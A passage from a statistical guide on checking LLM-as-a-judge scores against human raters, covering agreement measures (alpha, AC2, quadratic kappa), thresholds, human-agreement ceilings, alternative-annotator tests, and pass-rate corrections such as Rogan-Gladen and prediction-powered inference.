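Quadratic kappa compares two sets of scores for the same answers. If more than two people scored the answers, or some scores are missing, Krippendorff's alpha is more practical. Like kappa, alpha is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement, and it can use squared differences. For two raters who put every item in unordered categories, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, says the two are equal. In Norman and colleagues' results, Qwen 3 8B had a kappa of 0.289 and an alpha of 0.257 on JudgeBench.

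Alpha and quadratic kappa differ because alpha pools all the raters' scores before calculating the disagreement expected by chance, as if the raters were interchangeable. With squared differences and many answers, pooling halves the squared difference of the means in the denominator of the identity. For the harsh judge in case B, alpha would be $1 - 1.4/2.5 = 0.44$, compared with a quadratic kappa of 0.53.

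The shop also shouldn't treat a single alpha computed across its judge and five people as the judge's agreement with people, because ten of the 15 pairs of raters are pairs of people. It can measure that agreement directly by comparing the judge with each person separately or with the people's average score.

Gwet's AC2 is a better choice when nearly all scores are the same and the question is only whether the raters give similar scores. For the form of the legal summaries, AC2 was 0.98 and quadratic kappa was −0.11. Both correct the same weighted agreement of 98.7%, which gives nearly full credit for a gap of one point, for the agreement expected by chance. For kappa, that chance level is 98.8%, because two raters who give almost only 5s will almost always be close. AC2's estimate of chance agreement falls as scores cluster, and here it is about 18%.

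This makes AC2 stable, but it can also give a useless judge a high score. A program that gave every summary a 5 would have an AC2 of 0.99 with the first expert but a kappa of 0. The shop should therefore not use AC2 alone to decide whether its judge can find the unclear replies.

An error in points, with no correction for chance or spread, is often the most useful measure. The mean absolute difference is the easiest to explain. For the heart-rate recordings it is 0.30, so the two experts were on average 0.3 categories apart. The RMS difference gives more weight to large errors, and the difference of the means shows how severe the judge is. Unlike kappa, these measures don't change merely because the replies have become more alike, so they are better for checking whether a judge has become less accurate over time. But they depend on the scale, because half a point means much more on a scale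 from 1 to 5 than on one from 0 to 100.

The shop can publish the two means, the two standard deviations and the correlation alongside quadratic kappa. From these, a reader can calculate the RMS difference and see whether a low kappa comes from a harsh judge, as in case B, or from replies that hardly differ, as in case C.

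## Deciding whether an agreement value is high enough

The shop's clarity judge had a kappa of 0.71 with people on 1,000 replies. Before deciding whether that is enough, the shop has to know how precise the number is, because a value from a small sample can be far from the judge's real agreement. For a correlation, an approximate 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

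Here $n$ is the number of answers, and converting the two ends back gives the interval for $r$. A correlation of 0.70 has a $z$ of 0.867. With 100 answers, the ends are 0.668 and 1.066, which convert back to 0.58 and 0.79.

| Answers | 95% interval around 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 400 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many answers. For the whole interval to lie above 0.70, the shop has to observe an agreement value of about 0.82 with 50 answers, 0.79 with 100, or 0.75 with 400.

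Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, applies the same transformation to quadratic kappas. This works reasonably well unless the kappas are close to 1 or −1. The interval is less trustworthy when nearly every answer gets the same score. It is also too narrow when several replies answer the same question, because their errors tend to be similar. In that case, the shop can draw whole questions at random with replacement, recompute kappa, repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

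### Where the usual thresholds come from

The most familiar labels come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch. They called agreement slight for a kappa up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. These bands are only a convention, and they stay the same however serious a wrong score would be and however kappa is weighted. The two experts who classified the heart-rate recordings had a kappa of 0.55 without weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights, so their agreement counts as moderate by the first measure and substantial by the second.

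A round-number cutoff can also pass one judge and fail another when the data don't show a real difference between them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges that compared answers with a reference. To pass, a model needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average score of three people, because that level is commonly described as very strong. Of the 36 models that passed, six had correlations between 0.800 and 0.813. Even with 1,994 answers, the 95% interval around each of those six correlations extends below 0.80.

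The 0.70 rule comes from educational testing. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed it at the testing organisation ETS, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. According to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, three of their criteria are in wide use:

- The program's quadratic kappa or correlation with human scores is at least 0.70.
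- Its kappa with people is less than 0.10 below the kappa between two people.
- The average program score and the average human score differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The threshold is 0.70 because its square is 0.49, which means the program accounts for roughly half of the variance in the scores. Requiring half of the variance is also a choice, and it allows large individual errors. If a judge and a person have the same average and spread and a kappa of 0.70, their typical (RMS) difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.77$ standard deviations. With bell-shaped scores and a pass mark at the average, they would give different verdicts on about a quarter of the replies.

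Comparing the judge with two people doesn't show that the scores mean much. If the two people have a kappa of only 0.45 with each other, a judge with a kappa of 0.40 with them still meets the second criterion. Williamson and his co-authors also wrote their guidelines for programs that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, whereas the shop wants its judge to work alone.

Counting the consequences of using a judge is more useful than looking up a label for its agreement value. Without a judge, all 200 unclear replies would reach customers. The clarity judge catches 150 of them and sends 40 clear ones back for needless rewriting, which is worthwhile if rewriting takes little effort. The same judge might be useless for deciding which of two assistants writes 2% more clear replies, since it may make errors more often on one assistant's replies than on the other's.

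### The human ceiling

People make errors too, so even a perfect judge wouldn't agree with them perfectly. Classical test theory treats each human score as a true score plus a random error, where the true score is the average that a large pool of similar raters would give. If the errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between two raters is the share of variance that comes from the true scores:

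$$r_{12} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If two people's clarity scores correlate at 0.64, a scorer that always gave the true score would correlate at $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.80$ with either of them. A judge's correlation with one person can therefore exceed 0.64, and a judge at 0.70 is still well short of the 0.80 a perfect scorer would reach.

Whether that judge is better than a person depends on whose scores the shop compared it with. Averaging two people's scores removes part of their error, which makes the average easier to agree with:

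| Correlation of | with one person | with the average of two people |
|---|---|---|
| another person | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| an error-free scorer | 0.80 | 0.88 |

A judge that correlates 0.70 with the average of two people exceeds the human-human correlation of 0.64, but another person would correlate slightly better with that average. If the judge instead correlates 0.70 with individual people, its correlation with the true scores is $0.70/0.80 = 0.875$, which is higher than one person's 0.80. The average of two people would reach 0.88, so a judge called "superhuman" on this basis would be about as good as two ordinary raters combined.

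*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives these limits for quadratic kappa, which is close to the correlation when both sets of scores have the same mean and spread. In a simulation with very noisy raters, the two raters' scores had a kappa of 0.482 with each other, while the true scores had a kappa of 0.797 with the raters' average, close to the 0.806 that the formula predicted.

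He then estimated the limits for two collections of student essays, each scored by two people. Apart from the first row, these are kappas with the two raters' combined score:

| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with the other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| A scorer with one person's error | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| An error-free scorer | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Model based on BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

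On ELLIPSE, the BERT model (a small language model trained on scored essays) exceeds human-human agreement but still does worse than one person would. The stronger models exceed both benchmarks but remain clearly below the ceiling, although their setups differed somewhat.

The formulas assume that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters like long essays, the calculation treats that preference as part of the true score. A judge without that preference would then fall short of the agreement ceiling even if its scores were accurate.

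### Estimating error against the true score

With two human ratings for some of the answers, the shop can also estimate how far the judge is from the true scores. ETS researchers use the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) for this:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_H - \sigma_e^2}{\sigma_T^2}$$

$\text{MSE}_H$ is the mean squared difference between the judge's scores and one person's. Subtracting the variance of the human error, $\sigma_e^2$, leaves the judge's own squared error. PRMSE is 1 for a judge that always gives the true score and 0 for one that gives every reply the average score.

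Take human scores with a variance of 1, of which 0.64 is true variance and 0.36 is error. The judge has the same mean and spread as the people and a correlation of 0.70 with one person:

1. The mean squared difference from that person is $2 \times (1 - 0.70) = 0.60$.
2. Subtracting the human error leaves $0.60 - 0.36 = 0.24$.
3. PRMSE is $1 - 0.24/0.64 \approx 0.63$.

By the same calculation, another person's scores would have a PRMSE of 0.44, and the average of two people's would have 0.72.

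PRMSE has no accepted threshold. Casabianca and colleagues looked for one in an English test for school pupils. They took a writing task that a program scored almost perfectly (PRMSE 0.986), made its scores worse in various ways, and calculated how many of 11,532 pupils would be placed at a different level of written English than with human scores. At a PRMSE of 0.464, 3.2% of pupils would be placed differently when the task was worth 4.65% of the points, and 10.0% in a shortened test where it was worth 8.70%. With the original program, about 1% would be in both tests. The PRMSE required therefore depends on how much the task counts toward the total score.

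An estimated PRMSE can also be unreliable. Casabianca and colleagues mention another task with a PRMSE of only 0.25, although its quadratic kappa was 0.86 and the program's average score almost matched the human average. These figures can't all describe the same scores, because a kappa of 0.86 with equal averages implies a PRMSE of at least 0.43. Perhaps the PRMSE was estimated from a small subset of answers with two human ratings, or one of the figures was calculated from rounded scores.

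### Testing whether a judge can stand in for a person

None of these measures gives a yes or no. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that does. It needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 answers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each say whether 100 replies are clear. The shop first tests the judge against Ana:

1. For each reply, calculate how many of the other two people the judge agrees with, and how many Ana agrees with.
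2. Count the replies on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and those on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. Say the counts are 88 and 85.
3. Subtract a margin from Ana's share, because people cost more than a judge. With a margin of 0.10, the test is whether 0.88 is significantly higher than 0.75.
4. Repeat this for Ben and Carla, and correct for having run three tests.
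5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people, which here means two of the three.

In this example, the judge did better than Ana on 15 replies, worse on 12 and equally well on 73. The judge clearly passes with the margin ($p \approx 0.007$), but its lead of 15 to 12 would be nowhere near significant without it. Passing can therefore mean only that the judge isn't much worse than a person, so the shop should set the margin before it sees the data.

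Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some prompt on nine of the datasets. This count is generous because several models and prompts were tried on each dataset.

The procedure becomes impractical when different people rate different answers, as in most crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to this case. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of answers with, for example, three human labels each, replaces one label per answer with the judge's, and compares agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) before and after the replacement. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so disagreement may rise to 0.44, which is an alpha of 0.56. The judge passes if it stays within this limit in at least 95%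 of the draws.

Of 201 combinations of a judge and a dataset, 71 passed the test. When the researchers chose the best of five prompts for each combination, 95 passed. About 100 answers were often enough for the test. The researchers recommend it only when agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below that there is little agreement for the judge to preserve.

Both tests check whether the judge could replace one person in a group. The shop wants to replace the whole group, which is a bigger step because three people's separate errors partly cancel out and a single judge's errors don't. Careless raters also make either test easier to pass.

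### Which people the judge agrees with

A judge can agree well with one group of people and not at all with another. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows this with SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, with the same instructions. Narayanan had the open model Qwen2.5 32B score the summaries too, and computed these correlations:

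| | Average | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.550 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Judge and crowd | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Experts and crowd | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.622 | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

The same judge can therefore look decent or worthless depending on whose ratings it is compared with. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the low agreement with the crowd. Moving from a 0.5-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter one raised the average correlation with experts from 0.133 to 0.550, but the correlation with the crowd never rose above 0.053.

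Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the judge's low correlation of 0.039 either. The reliability of the panels' average ratings was 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts and 0.82 to 0.83 for the crowd. By the ceiling formula, a scorer could reach a correlation of about 0.91 with the crowd's average, so correcting for noise would barely change the judge's result.

The experts and the crowd seem to have rated different things. Differences between summarisation systems explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would give. The crowd's ratings depended more on the article. However reliable those ratings are, they are no use for ranking summarisation systems.

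Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. The rating procedures may explain it, since the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once, on their own. Another possible cause is a data error. If the crowdworkers' ratings had been attached to the wrong summaries of the same article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another, but their ratings would be unrelated to the experts, the judge and the system. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduce the published agreement among crowdworkers, but such an error wouldn't change that agreement. The study covers one dataset and one family of judges, and it doesn't show which panel is right.

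*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect with other judges on the same summaries. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation with human quality estimates was 0.408 when the estimates were based on all eight raters and 0.688 when they were based on only the experts.

The shop wants to know whether a customer who has never read the policy could understand the reply. Its staff know what section 4.2 says, so they are the wrong raters for this question. The shop should recruit people who resemble its customers and report who they were along with the kappa. Staff are better raters of whether the stated reason agrees with the policy.

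### Single replies and whole systems

Agreement on single answers and agreement on the ranking of systems can be very different. Suppose the shop compares many assistants, and the differences between their average clarity account for 4% of the variance in single scores. Assume that the judge and the people both pick up these differences but otherwise have nothing in common. Their scores for single replies then correlate only 0.04. If both score 400 replies from each assistant, the averages correlate

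$$\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.96/400} \approx 0.94$$

This judge would be excellent for ranking the assistants and hopeless for choosing which replies to rewrite.

Conversely, a judge's scores may correlate at 0.8 with people's scores on single replies, yet be 0.3 points too high for one assistant, perhaps because the judge and that assistant are the same model. If another assistant is really 0.2 points better, the judge will rank it lower.

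In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), three LLM judges rated 2,500 replies on five traits, including caution and verbosity, and people rated 300 of those replies. People agreed little with one another on single replies, with intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.43. The average human and judge ratings for each of the 25 models still correlated at 0.51 across the five traits (95% interval 0.28 to 0.66). For deference, the correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.59).

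Those intervals are wide because a correlation between systems has only one data point per system. With five assistants, even an observed correlation of 0.90 has an approximate interval from 0.09 to 0.99, however many replies the shop scores. If the shop has only two assistants, it can instead check whether the judge and the people find the same difference between the two assistants.

Good overall agreement also doesn't show which individual cases need a person to check them. Cong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion being rated. They then measured how far the actual ratings were from the predictions. Even between the experts and the larger judges, whose estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.688, these distances correlated at only 0.092. So the summaries that people rated erratically were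 mostly not the ones that the judges rated erratically. If the shop sends a person only the replies that people find hard to rate, it will miss many that the judge rates erratically.

### Reliability figures that need no human labels

Reliability statistics that need only the judge's own verdicts avoid the expense of human ratings, but they can mislead. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested three of them. He built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that it might contain. He chose which claims went into each answer, so he knew every correct verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and gave usable verdicts for 180 of them, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

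The best known of the three statistics, KR-20, is high when the items on a checklist rank the answers consistently:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

In the formula for KR-20, $K$ is the number of items, $p_j$ is the share of answers that meet item $j$, and $\sigma^2_{\text{total}}$ is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a low value here is not evidence against the judge. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as Zhu made the answers differ more in how many claims they contained.

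The values are nearly identical partly by luck. If the judge had made errors at the same rates but independently, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. Its actual errors clustered in certain questions and answers, which raised KR-20 again. Errors that cluster this way can therefore make a judge look more reliable.

The other two statistics apply when an answer needs a minimum number of claims to pass. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates how often the verdict would match the one from a much longer checklist of the same kind. Neither is the share of verdicts that are correct:

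| Claims needed to pass | Judge's real accuracy | Dependability: judge | Dependability: correct verdicts | Livingston-Lewis: judge | Livingston-Lewis: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

At a pass mark of 4, the judge gets higher values than the correct verdicts on both statistics. Applying the 0.70 rule to any of these numbers would be a mistake. Zhu advises reporting each number next to the value for the correct verdicts, if a team has those verdicts, along with the false passes and false fails for every checklist item. His judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items caused 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five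 would be a good start.

### What agreement in other studies can predict

Researchers have compared many LLM judges with people, but the published agreement values vary too much for the shop to skip its own test. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. Quadratic kappas ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 and correlations from 0.05 to 0.91. Within one study, kappas ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and essays.

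The reviewers didn't calculate an average because the studies differed so much and some reported only their best result. They noticed higher agreement with detailed rubrics and example essays, but no study isolated these effects. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were the most common judges, so the low values may be weak evidence about current models.

Hardy's meta-analysis combines 890 results for ten short-answer questions from a well-known set of schoolwork to find which factors are associated with a higher kappa between model and human scores. Agreement was lower on reading questions than on science questions. It was also lower for GPT-style models than for models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once, though Hardy allows that poor implementation may have contributed to this difference. Because results for different model types also differ in other ways, he advises trusting only the direction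 of such effects.

How well people agreed with one another on a question didn't predict how well the models agreed with them. The estimate was 0.00, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.28, but this is weak evidence because there were only ten questions. It is still consistent with a ceiling, which limits how high a judge's agreement can go but doesn't ensure that the judge reaches it. Nearly all the papers Hardy had to exclude either didn't report quadratic kappa or left out some of the ten questions, and he suspects these omissions were meant to hide bad results.

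The shop should therefore calculate agreement separately for each common type of refund case, such as late returns, damaged goods and missing parcels. Overall kappa could be 0.75 even if kappa for damaged goods were only 0.40, and the shop could hardly detect that difference with only 20 damaged-goods replies in the sample.

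## Putting the judge's error into the reported result

A kappa of 0.71 measures how well the judge's verdicts match people's on individual replies. It doesn't measure the error in the figure the shop wants to publish, such as "81% of our explanations are clear". That error depends on whether the judge's mistakes cancel out over many replies.

Suppose the judge's error on a single score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the errors on any two replies have an average correlation of $\rho$. The error in the average of $n$ scores then has a standard deviation of

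$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 point and the errors are independent, this is 0.03 points for 1,000 replies and 0.01 for 10,000. With a correlation of only 0.04, it is 0.20 points in both cases, because scoring more replies doesn't average out an error that most of them share. Such a correlation could arise if the judge overrates replies that cite a section number and the assistant often cites one.

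The same thing happens with pass rates. The clarity judge came within a point of the true 80% only because its 50 false passes and 40 false fails nearly cancelled out. With the same 91% agreement, it would have reported 89% if all 90 errors had been false passes, and 71% if all had been false fails. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) applies this to rankings. At 91% agreement, and with no other information about the errors, two assistants' pass rates would have to differ by more than 18 points before the shop could be sure that the judge ranks them correctly.

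High agreement can even make a false result more likely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated biased judges scoring equally good groups of answers and counted how often a standard statistical test reported a difference. On rating scales, these false alarms were most common when quadratic kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, and returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because a small bias is easier to detect when the judge has little random error, and the test can't distinguish bias from a real difference. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false alarm rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. The exact rates depend on the biases built into the simulation.

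### Correcting a pass rate

If the shop knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the judge's pass rate to the true one. A judge passes most of the clear replies and some of the unclear ones, so its pass rate is

$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

where $\theta$ is the true share of clear replies, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. Solving for $\theta$ gives

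$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for LLM judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 700 of 1,000 replies, the corrected rate is $0.50/0.70 \approx 71.4\%$. As a check, 714 clear replies would give 643 correct passes and 286 unclear ones would give 57 false passes, for a total of 700.

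The correction is small here, but its size depends on the assistant's true pass rate. The judge's raw pass rate is right only when the true rate equals $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$, here 67%. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below that value and too low when it is above. For the clarity judge from the first section (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.75), the value is 83%, so its raw pass rate was close for an assistant with 80% clear replies. If only 50% of the assistant's replies were clear, the same judge's raw pass rate would be 60%.

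The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have scored. With $n$ judged replies, and $m_1$ clear and $m_0$ unclear replies in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

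Suppose people labelled 100 clear and 100 unclear replies:

1. The choice of the 1,000 replies contributes $0.21/1000 = 0.00021$.
2. Uncertainty about the specificity contributes $0.286^2 \times 0.16/100 \approx 0.00013$.
3. Uncertainty about the sensitivity contributes $0.714^2 \times 0.09/100 \approx 0.00046$.
4. The sum is 0.00080. Dividing by $0.70^2$ gives 0.0016, whose square root is 0.040.
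5. The 95% interval is $1.96 \times 0.040$ on either side, so 71.4% ± 8 points.

If the shop ignored the judge's errors, it would report 70% ± 3. Lee and colleagues' published interval adds a small adjustment that makes it more accurate for small calibration sets. In this example, the interval runs from 64% to 80%.

Having the judge score 10,000 replies instead of 1,000 only narrows the interval from ±7.9 points to ±6.9, and no number of replies can bring it below ±6.8 with this calibration set. Doubling the human labels to 200 of each kind, with 1,000 replies, narrows it to ±6.3. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labels between clear and unclear replies. Dividing the original 200 labels this way, into about 125 and 75, would only narrow the interval to ±7.7.

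In simulations with a similar judge, Lee and colleagues found that the corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected one almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. They also tested the method on win rates from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits of the data, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

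With intervals this wide, the judge may not be worth using. Only 28.6% of replies are unclear, so people would have to label about 350 random replies to find 100 unclear ones. Those labels alone would estimate the share of clear replies with an interval of ±4.7 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels on their own. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%. At 90%, the corrected judge does better only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

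The formula is more useful when the shop can reuse an old calibration set. If the judge passes 60% of next month's replies, the corrected rate is 57.1%, and the shop doesn't have to label any new replies. This works even though the share of clear replies has changed, as long as the judge's error rates on clear and unclear replies have each stayed the same.

### One calibration set for two assistants

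The shop may also want to reuse the calibration set for a second assistant. Suppose the judge passes 74% of that assistant's replies. If the judge's error rates are the same as for the first assistant, the corrected figure is 77.1%, a lead of 5.7 points over the first assistant. But if the judge's specificity on the second assistant's replies is 0.70, perhaps because that assistant's unclear replies are more fluent, the corrected figure is $0.44/0.60 \approx 73.3\%$, and the lead shrinks to 1.9 points.

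Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for this error. If the shop measures the judge on assistant B's replies and applies the result to assistant A, the estimate for A is off by

$$\frac{\theta_A\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta_A)\,\Delta q_0}{J_B}$$

Here $\Delta q_1$ is the judge's sensitivity on A minus its sensitivity on B, and $\Delta q_0$ is the same difference for specificity. $J$ is Youden's $J$, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the example, the error is $0.267 \times 0.10/0.70 \approx 3.8$ points, the difference between 77.1% and 73.3%. With a $J$ of 0.1, the same mismatch would cause an error seven times as large.

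A shared calibration set also makes the comparison look more precise than it is, because much of the uncertainty about the judge cancels when both assistants get the same correction. If the judge's verdicts on the two assistants' replies to the same question are unrelated, the interval around the 5.7-point lead is ±5.7 points. With separate calibration sets of 200 labels each, the lead would be 1.9 points with an interval of ±12. The shop would probably not notice from the labels that the judge's specificity differs between the assistants, either. With 100 unclear replies from each assistant, the difference between 0.80 and 0.70 has an interval of ±12 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

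Fiedler tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. A random third of the questions served for calibration and the rest as the test. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

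| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, with Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ (explained below) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

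In biology, correcting the scores with a shared calibration set put Qwen far ahead with high confidence, although Gemma was better. This was worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. The diagnostics included a clear warning, because the judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. In maths, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero (−0.25 to 0.02), so the judge seemed about equally good on both models. The shared correction still significantly favoured Qwen, although the two models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration set.

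Hiding the final answers made the judges' job unusually hard. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may also have been right, because a model can reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning. Better judges on easier questions would have a higher $J$ and smaller errors. Still, the shop should label replies from both assistants before it publishes a comparison.

### Combining human labels with the judge's verdicts

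Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses human labels to correct the judge, but without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The judge scores every reply, and people label a random sample of them. The corrected rate is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled replies plus the average difference between the people and the judge on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p_{\text{unlabelled}} + (\hat\theta_{\text{people}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

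Say the shop has 1,000 replies and people label 200 at random. They find 146 clear (73%), and the judge passes 142 of the same 200 (71%), including 11 false passes. On the other 800 replies the judge passes 558 (69.75%). The corrected rate is $69.75 + (73 - 71) = 71.75\%$.

When the judge is poor, its verdicts can add more noise than information. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives them a weight $\lambda$:

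$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \hat\theta_{\text{people}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The best value increases with how well the judge predicts people's verdicts, and here it is about 0.53. The estimate becomes $73 - 0.53 \times 1.25 \approx 72.3\%$. This is a little below the human figure because the unlabelled replies seem slightly worse than the labelled ones.

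The same data give these results with each method:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People's 200 labels alone | 73.0% | ±6.2 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 71.2% | ±8.2 |
| PPI | 71.8% | ±5.9 |
| PPI++ | 72.3% | ±4.9 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI always has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity formula in large samples. They also prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any such method can be. Simulations with smaller samples gave the same ranking.

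But PPI needs labels from a random sample of the replies it reports on. If the shop built its calibration set from equal numbers of clear and unclear replies, people would pass 50% of them and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 would pass 55%. PPI would then subtract 5 points from the judge's 70% and report 65%, while the sensitivity and specificity formula would still give the true rate of 71.4%. PPI++ is therefore better if people can label a fresh random sample for each assistant. The older formula is better if the shop has an existing calibration set with a different mix of replies, provided that the judge's error rates carry over.

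The labelled replies must also not have been used to adjust the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge will do better on them than on other replies, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo warns against even informal adjustments. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system, and never fewer than 15. With a small sample, the judge may agree with every human label by luck. A judge that is wrong on 10% of replies gets 30 in a row right about 4% of the time, and PPI would then treat it as perfect. As a cautious remedy, Arawjo suggests adding two invented replies to the labelled set, one false pass and one false fail, and disclosing them.

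PPI works for average ratings on a scale as well as for pass rates. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to search engines, where people label individual documents but the reported score is for a whole query.

In Fiedler's test, even PPI++ overestimated Gemma's lead in biology, and its interval missed the true value. Every estimate used the same random split into calibration and test questions, so this may have been one unlucky draw. Even so, the accuracy of a correction depends on the labelled sample.

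### How many human labels a judge can save

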